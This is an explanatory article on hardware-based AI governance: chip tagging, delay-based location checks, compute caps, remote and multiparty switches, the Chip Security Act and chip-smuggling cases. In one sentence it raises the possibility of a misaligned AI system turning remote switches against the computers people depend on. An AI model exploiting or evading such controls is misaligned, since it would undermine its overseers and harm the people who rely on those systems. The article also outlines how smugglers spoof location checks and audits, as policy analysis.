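# Compute caps and remote switches on AI chips, compared with chip tagging

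## What are compute caps, chip switches and chip tagging?

Compute caps, chip switches and chip tagging are three ways governments could control AI through the hardware that runs it. A compute cap is a binding limit on computing power, or "compute". It might apply to a chip, a cluster of chips, a training run, a company, a country or a year's production. A chip switch is a built-in mechanism that lets someone other than the user stop a chip, slow it down or keep it from starting. Chip tagging gives each AI chip an identifier, which an authority uses to record or check who owns the chip and where it is.

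*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) includes compute caps, chip switches and chip tagging in a list of hardware policies. Tagging lets an authority know where the chips are, while caps and switches limit what anyone can do with them.

### Chips, operations, training and inference

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training and running large AI models. The usual example is the H100, which according to its maker, Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 700 watts and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second. Newer Nvidia chips have largely displaced it, but it is still used as a unit of measurement. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026), converts all other AI chips into "H100-equivalents". Link speed matters as much as computing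 speed, because the largest models do not fit on one chip and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk used connection speed to distinguish AI chips from gaming chips, since some gaming chips are about as powerful but have slower connections. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

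The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* legally defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. Engineers rate a chip in FLOP per second and a training run in total FLOP, just as they would measure a car's speed in kilometres per hour and a journey in kilometres. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Nvidia advertises twice that, assuming the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30% of it in their estimates. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about six and a half months to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold the US government set in 2023 for requiring developers to report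 a training run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Training builds a model by having chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, and one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. But popular services answer so many questions that inference uses most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

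A limit on large chip clusters would mainly affect training, because training a leading model takes thousands of tightly linked chips working together, while an operator can spread inference over many small sites. If the limit counted only the run that produces the released model, it would miss much of the compute used in development. Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took up more than half of development compute at the three companies it examined.

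### Why policymakers look to hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties.

*Detectability* means that outsiders can find large-scale AI computing. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that satellites can photograph. However, an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another facility, and a photograph does not show which programs run inside.

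*Excludability* means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Those companies could in principle refuse even the best-known developers.

*Quantifiability* means that people can count chips and measure their performance. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough to draw over 10 gigawatts. Its analysts based this estimate on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. This method gives a fair idea of the total, but it cannot show where an individual chip is, whereas tagging would.

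*Supply chain concentration* means that a few firms control the steps needed to make an AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the processors for the leading American designers and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relies on for its most advanced chips. Design is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. On a wider count that includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's share of the AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5%. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at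 the end of 2025.

What probably matters most for tagging, caps and switches is that a handful of firms account for most of the world's new AI chips. A government with authority over those firms could have them add an identifier or a lock to those chips before they left the factory. China's Huawei is the obvious exception, with about 3% of shipments, according to Voronoi.

### The February 2024 proposals

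Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge led a group of nineteen authors who asked whether governments could find more precise instruments than US export controls. The United States introduced those controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and they apply according to who the buyer is. The group described twelve mechanisms that serve three purposes: making AI development visible to regulators, allocating compute among users, and enforcing rules. The group did not endorse the twelve as a package, and its members state that they differ widely over which, if any, would be desirable.

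Tagging belongs to the first group. Manufacturers would add a unique physical identifier to each AI chip during production. Producers, sellers and resellers would then report every transfer to an international registry, and auditors would look for missing chips. The Asterisk essay had already proposed a registry and pointed out that manufacturers already number their advanced chips with marks that are fairly hard to remove. Sastry and colleagues wanted a tamper-resistant identifier but left open how to add one cheaply without harming the chip.

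Several of the options limit quantity. One is an annual quota on the production of AI chips, which the authors themselves call crude. Another would have cloud companies restrict how much compute a customer may use. The authors use "compute caps" only for a limit on networking between chips. A capped chip would communicate at full speed with an approved group of other chips and far more slowly with everything else. A buyer could still own thousands of chips, but could not efficiently combine them to train a very large model.

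The switches come in two forms. In the first, which the authors call remote enforcement, a chip carries a digitally signed licence that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence lapses, the chip stops or slows down. In the second, multiparty control, chips begin a job only after several parties, such as a government regulator, an independent auditor or an international body, have signed it cryptographically. The authors describe this as distributing control over a metaphorical "start switch" and compare it to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open.

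### "Start switch", "smart switch" and "kill switch"

These proposals reached the public in simplified form. The University of Cambridge's news release of 14 February, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), described compute caps as built-in limits on how many other chips each AI chip can connect with, and kept the term "start switch". A day later, The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) referred to tags, "compute caps" and "smart switches", the last apparently a garbled "start switch". It also said that the switches would "terminate dangerous use", while the start switch that Sastry and colleagues had in mind would prevent a job from beginning. Flaherty's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, in the trade publication eeNews Europe, described simply a "switch" shared among several parties. PC Gamer went furthest with its headline, *AI kill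 switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*, though Sastry and colleagues do use the term "kill switches" in the part of their paper that deals with risks.

Confusing a kill switch with an expiring licence matters because they fail in opposite ways. A kill switch disables a running chip by remote command, so the chip keeps working if the command never arrives, perhaps because the owner has unplugged the network cable. An expiring licence lets the chip work only while it has valid permission, so a chip cut off from the network stops when its licence runs out. This is more secure, but a lost message or a fault at the licensing office could also idle a lawful data centre. Under multiparty control, the chip likewise stops without valid permission, and several parties must agree to grant it.

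### Caps and thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which extra duties apply. It is easy to mistake for a cap because both are numbers written into rules. The best-known number in American AI policy was a threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any single-site cluster with fast internal links and a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence explains in *What role can compute play in AI governance* that such thresholds are meant to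 limit further scrutiny to the systems above them, and adds that the EU AI Act sets similar ones.

None of this prohibited a company from training a larger model. Grok 4, for example, was trained with roughly five times the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under that threshold, its developer would have to notify the government and share test results, whereas a cap at the same level would prohibit the training run. Some of the licensing schemes that Sastry and colleagues discuss would require permission to use large amounts of compute, so the threshold would act as a cap for any company whose application the regulator rejected.

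### How firmly the authors stood behind the proposals

Sastry and colleagues call the enforcement measures built into hardware "highly speculative" and say their feasibility and robustness are unproven. They present the measures as directions for research and leave out many of the engineering details that would determine whether a lock could withstand an attack. These caveats apply to the networking caps and to both kinds of switch.

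They go further on switches, warning against using them in ordinary circumstances. Remote enforcement may be justified, they write, only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because criminals, hostile states or even a misaligned AI system could turn the same mechanism against the computers people depend on. They also reserve multiparty control for extreme scenarios, and note that a veto shared among many parties can block useful work as well as dangerous work. They object to a production quota partly because scarcity would raise prices and hurt users who already struggle to afford compute, and partly because societies rarely let policymakers set the pace of an entire technical field.

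They are less critical of the registry, but before anyone builds it, they want governments to settle who could see the records, how an oppressive state might misuse them, and whether small users could be exempt. For hardware controls in general, they recommend exempting consumer devices and reviewing the rules at least once a year. They would also limit advance controls on compute to risks that later penalties cannot adequately address, such as harms so large that no company could pay for them.

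## What can tagging do, and where does it stop?

A complete tagging system would add a location check to the identifiers, registry, transfer reports and audits that Sastry and colleagues proposed. The check uses a signal sent over the network to estimate where a chip is. Registration, reporting and audits resemble the way governments keep track of cars. The location check is newer and is central to the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject.

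### Identifier, registry, report and audit

The simplest identifier is a serial number marked on the chip, which an inspector must be next to the chip to read. To identify itself from a distance, the chip needs a secret cryptographic key stored in its circuits. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature without learning the key. Because the number is new each time, a recorded answer won't work later.

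Tagging is most vulnerable to someone with physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that such a person may be able to extract the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising a chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, not among millions of chips.

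*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a typical registry entry as holding the chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it runs.

The registry entry is accurate only if sellers report every sale correctly. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out to his interviewer, Tavenner, that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. If a seller fails to report a sale, the registry still lists that seller as the owner, and the seller has to account for a chip it no longer has, which gives honest sellers a good reason to report.

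Auditors can find out that chips are missing by checking a random sample. If an owner has secretly sold 5% of a large stock, a random sample of 60 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This works only if the auditors choose the sample themselves and identify the actual chips. Reading the labels on the boxes is not enough, as a recent criminal case shows.

### How smugglers get past paper records

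On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing three men linked to Super Micro, a Silicon Valley company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, of conspiring to divert servers to China. The men are Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company ordered the servers, and that they then went on to China in unmarked boxes with false shipping documents (The Washington Times, 2026).

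The inspectors saw dummy servers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters report that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers loosening the labels on the real servers with hair dryers and sticking them on the dummies. An auditor who checked those labels against a registry would have found that they matched.

Prosecutors say the servers purchased were worth about $2.5 billion, and that more than half a billion dollars' worth reached China between April and mid-May 2025 alone. Some outlets, including Fox News, describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. Sun has since pleaded guilty, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), published in October. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

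Official trade statistics have similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling, but not proof, because two customs services can classify the same goods differently. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace other routes, including purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a chip importer with $4.6 billion of business whose ownership was already under American scrutiny.

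Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip matched an H100, they would amount to about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The uncertainty is large because researchers have to extrapolate from the more than ten schemes that investigators and journalists have found. The true total is twice the known one if those schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times the known one if they account for a tenth.

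Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). American investigators have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments they thought were likely to end up in China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Such a device can help build a criminal case, but it follows only one shipment, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. A location check built into the chip would avoid both problems.

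### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

A location check has to work even when the chip's owner is lying, which rules out the most obvious methods. With GPS, the chip calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. But the signals may not penetrate a data centre, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. The chip could instead report which phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses it detects. This can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but it typically requires an added antenna and relies on public networks that are easy to manipulate.

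IAPS therefore favours measuring the delay of a signal, although this locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the calculation is:

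greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the landmark, and one after 5 milliseconds within about 500. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but it cannot prove that a chip is far away. An owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply means the chip must be within a small area. Export-control researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply could come from a distant chip, a congested network, an indirect cable route, or an owner who deliberately delays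 the reply.

Suppose a company has registered its chips in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres, so it cannot be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. But if the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. The regulator then learns little beyond the fact that the owner has not proved the chip is in Singapore.

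That is often enough for export control. A regulator can require the owner to show that a chip is near an approved place, and treat any failure as a reason to investigate. IAPS considers this much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world. Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location to the area where all their circles overlap. The task is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border.

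An owner can cheat in two ways. The first is to make a distant chip look close by replying faster than the regulator expects. If the regulator assumes ordinary internet speeds, a private fibre line is enough to do this. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre removes most of this advantage, but a radio signal travels through air faster still, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 1-millisecond reply could come from up to 150 kilometres away. The second way is to extract the chip's key and leave it on a device near the landmark while the chip goes abroad. The calculation would then locate the device instead of the chip. Tee and Happel want to prevent this second attack with hardware fingerprints.

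A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no reply. The cause could be smuggling, but it could also be a broken cable, a shipment in transit or a secure data centre with no internet connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a later IAPS report, notes that delay checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. In the Super Micro case, the real servers might not have replied, but the dummies could not have replied for them unless someone had first extracted the keys.

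### CSET's comparison of the methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, September 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examine whether location checks would be worth their cost as a tool for enforcing export controls. They compare physical inspections, inspections in which the owner mails in the chip, video inspections, inventory-management software and geolocation. The geolocation methods they consider are satellite positioning, network-based methods and signal delay, which they call ping-based location verification.

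They judged each method by four criteria: whether others can verify the result, whether the method is accurate enough, whether it is secure against cheating, and whether an inspector can repeat it. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar is somewhat more favourable to video in which the auditor directs the camera, as a cheaper alternative to a visit, but warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

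The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than signal delay. This result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody has yet run such a system at full scale. Still, it is plausible, because a landmark can query thousands of chips for little more than the cost of querying one, while every inspection takes staff and travel.

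The absolute cost is less certain. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests that the IAPS estimate was somewhat low. The chips themselves may need little work. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that they already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update (new low-level software). Someone would still have to run secure landmarks close enough to the world's data centres for the location checks to be useful.

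CSET recommends a central system of signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. At first, companies could choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a test period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could decide whether to mandate one. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would in effect keep a registry of where each chip is supposed to be, even as chips change hands. Without a registry, there is no expected location to compare with the result of a location check. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS operate the servers, so that companies do not inspect themselves.

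Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET finds "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and believes these have received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it wrote that delay checks combined with a registry would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state. That exception is substantial because much of the demand comes from China, whose government could presumably help smugglers if it chose to.

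### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

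The bill would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The mechanism need not be inside the chip, since the definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures and expressly allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Companies might also satisfy the requirement with written attestations or signal-delay checks, depending on what the department accepts. For data centres with no outside connection, an audit may be the only practical choice.

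Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original bill. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes the relevant clauses at length. Most of the deadlines had doubled:

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
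| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that the assessment supports | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

Under the March text, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, or ever. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Inspections should therefore be random or at very short notice, which the bill allows but does not require.

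The reporting rule suits location checks based on signal delay fairly well. A company would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. Officials would not need proof that the chip is in China, which a slow reply could never give them. The department may also keep a registry of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not have to. Without one, it would be harder to check one company's account of a chip against another's.

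Some critics feared the bill would go further on switches than it does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The quoted words keep the bill from requiring a kill switch, but they do not prohibit a company from adding one voluntarily. The Fund, which supports the bill, nevertheless describes the clause as forbidding both features.

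The Chip Security Act's prospects improved at the end of 2026, when Congress took it up as part of the annual defence bill, which lawmakers almost always pass. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act among the measures added. The Act was not yet law as of 8 December 2026, and negotiators may have changed the deadlines and clauses that the committee approved in March.

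### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Shortly after the bill was introduced, Hoefer (2025) had already argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that it was not yet a viable solution and risked doing more harm than good.

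Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor, gives a different account of the industry's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had discussed the technical details with him and responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, reports that Foster said they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

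On its own, this would be weak evidence, since it is one politician's recollection of private talks about his own bill. But it agrees with what Nvidia has done in public. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country the chips were in, though Nvidia would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the tool in written testimony to the Senate as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

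The two sides are partly answering different questions. Foster's account concerns whether a chip can be made to respond to a location check, and Nvidia very probably can do that. The association's doubts make more sense if they concern a compulsory system that has to work across many countries, companies and networks, against owners who want to defeat it. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works, and it is much harder to build than a monitoring tool for willing customers. However, the March text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and it allows audits as an alternative. The claim that companies could not comply is therefore weak, although scheduled audits might not catch many smugglers.

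### Detection without enforcement

Even a perfect location check would miss some of what export controls are meant to prevent. A chip can sit where its owner registered it, in Malaysia for example, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Avellar therefore separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what purpose. Identifying the user means checking company ownership and business records. To detect a dangerous training run, a regulator would need information about the chip's work, which neither a serial number nor a signal delay provides.

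When a check reveals a diverted chip, people have to act on it. Avellar writes that these mechanisms "detect violations rather than enforce compliance", and recommends pairing them with investigations and penalties. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for this work, although the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027. Its agents cannot seize a server in a Chinese data centre, so the chip that set off the alert keeps running. They can trace the chip back to the seller who let it be diverted, prosecute anyone within their reach and block that seller's next order. This could reduce future smuggling considerably, especially if alerts come within days instead of years.

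A mobile network operator can refuse to connect a stolen phone because every phone has a unique number that the operator can check against a list. An AI chip needs no operator's permission to calculate, so putting its number on a list does not stop it from working. IAPS describes how a regulator could restrict chips through "region locking", under which a chip would stop or slow down if it could not verify its location. The location check would then control a switch, which is the kind of geofencing that the Chip Security Act says it does not require.

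## What exactly could be capped?

Tagging records where an AI chip is, but the owner can still run anything on it. A compute cap limits the computing itself. Since "compute" can refer to operations, to chips or to the connections between them, the term covers six quite different rules:

| What the rule caps | What someone has to count | Who could count it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
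| Links between chips | Data per second, or the number of chips in a group | The manufacturer, or inspectors at the data centre | Data moves too slowly to train a large model |
| One training run | Total operations | The developer, with checks by a regulator | The run has to stop, or may not begin |
| A data centre or company | Operations per second its chips can perform | The owner, with checks against a registry | The owner may not add chips, or must keep them at a monitored site |
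| A country | Combined performance of the chips it imports | The exporting government | The exporting government refuses further licences |
| Yearly production | Chips that leave the factories | Chipmakers and inspectors | Factories stop making AI chips until the next year |
| Cloud use | Chip-hours or operations per customer | The cloud company | The cloud company refuses the customer more compute |

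### A worked example

The size of a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run:

total operations = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a developer plans to use 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. That is roughly 40% of its peak, somewhat better than the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assume. The run would total about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or one-sixteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Different limits would affect it very differently:

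| Rule | Effect on the planned run |
|---|---|
| Run cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations | None. The same chips would need almost eight years to reach the cap. |
| Run cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The run has to stop on day 29, about a third of the way through. |
| Cluster cap of 1,000 chips | The run takes 900 days instead of 90. |
| Time limit of 30 days | The run stops at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless the developer uses 30,000 chips. |
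| Cluster cap of 1,000 chips and time limit of 30 days | The run stops at about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. |

A developer can get around a cluster cap by training for longer, or around a time limit by using more chips. Together the two limits work like a run cap, and inspectors can check them by counting chips and days without measuring any computation. But if the time limit were 30 days, a developer could save the half-trained model on day 30 and start a "new" run from it on day 31, so any limit on training needs to define what counts as a single run.

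### What counts as one training run?

The broadest definition comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building AI that people could not control. It would count every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation, the main training and any later fine-tuning. If a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A developer therefore could not stay under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> by using a model trained with that much computation to teach a much smaller one.

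Aguirre doesn't count trial models that people examined and discarded, so the count would miss many experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI found that such work accounts for much of the compute used in development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, and it sets a separate, lower limit for "post-training", which is any further training after the initial run.

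The lower limit targets existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the treaty would allow, and had released the weights of many for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could prohibit large-scale retraining. The post-training limit would also largely close the day-31 loophole, because a developer who resumed training an old model would have only a tenth of the normal allowance.

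### Where the proposals set the limit

The proposed caps on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later. By then, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art, had used 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Aguirre proposed starting at 10<sup>27</sup>, which was more than any model had used at the time and is about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

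The gap reflects different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable at all, and they leave a margin because better algorithms can make AI more capable with the same compute. Aguirre wants the cap as a backstop against superintelligence and would rely on liability law and safety regulation for less extreme systems.

The MIRI treaty divides training runs into three bands. Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers need no permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they must report the run in advance, show inspectors their code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. Above 10<sup>24</sup>, the treaty prohibits training, although its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. For post-training,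 the prohibition begins at 10<sup>23</sup>.

Aguirre's plan would begin with the US government asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10<sup>25</sup>, and chipmakers would have to meet new hardware requirements. An international agreement and agency would follow, and the agency could later lower the cap. Clusters above 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running, so their chips would need a switch.

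Aguirre's rules would allow the 90-day run in the example but require the developer to register it. The MIRI treaty would prohibit it, because the 10,000 chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs but does not commit to a specific compute limit. It mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster as examples of thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny in regulatory proposals. Under its scheme, an expert panel would regularly revise the limit, and would have reason to lower it if a new model matched the test results of earlier ones with less compute.

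Any cap seems to need a procedure for updating it. Sytsma (2026) notes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year.

### Who counts the operations?

A regulator can count the chips in a building but cannot see from outside how many operations have gone into a model. The simplest solution is to ask the developer. Aguirre would start with well-documented estimates every three months, then gradually raise the standard until each model output came with a cryptographic proof of the compute behind it.

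A developer who wants to break the rule will not report honestly. For such cases, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "compute accounting". The data centre logs what its chips do, and a verifier reruns some of the logged jobs to check the records. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is not enough for a prohibited run.

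In the example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so to rule out a secret run of that size, the operator would have to account for at least 14.7 million. That assumes the secret run would be no more efficient than the example. If the verifier assumed the chips could run at their full 16-bit peak, the operator would have to account for 18.8 million. The verifier would also have to add up the unexplained chip-hours at every data centre that could have taken part.

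Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult between rival states, because the verifier must rerun the jobs in a place that both sides trust not to leak their secrets. They are more hopeful about on-site inspectors, who can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

The chips could also keep the count themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. The next chip adds its own operations to the receipt and passes it on. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model, and the hardware can halt the run when the count reaches the cap. The secure processors were not available in 2025, and the researchers expected them to need several years of work.

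A separate cap on each chip would be easier to build but easier to avoid, because the developer could divide a large run into many small jobs that each stayed under the limit. The receipts are meant to prevent this by tracking the model from chip to chip.

### Clusters and companies

A cap on operations per second is much easier to check than a cap on total operations in a training run. An inspector only has to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, and a chip registry would already hold most of that information. The per-second cap also applies before training begins, while a cap on total operations may take effect only when a model is nearly finished.

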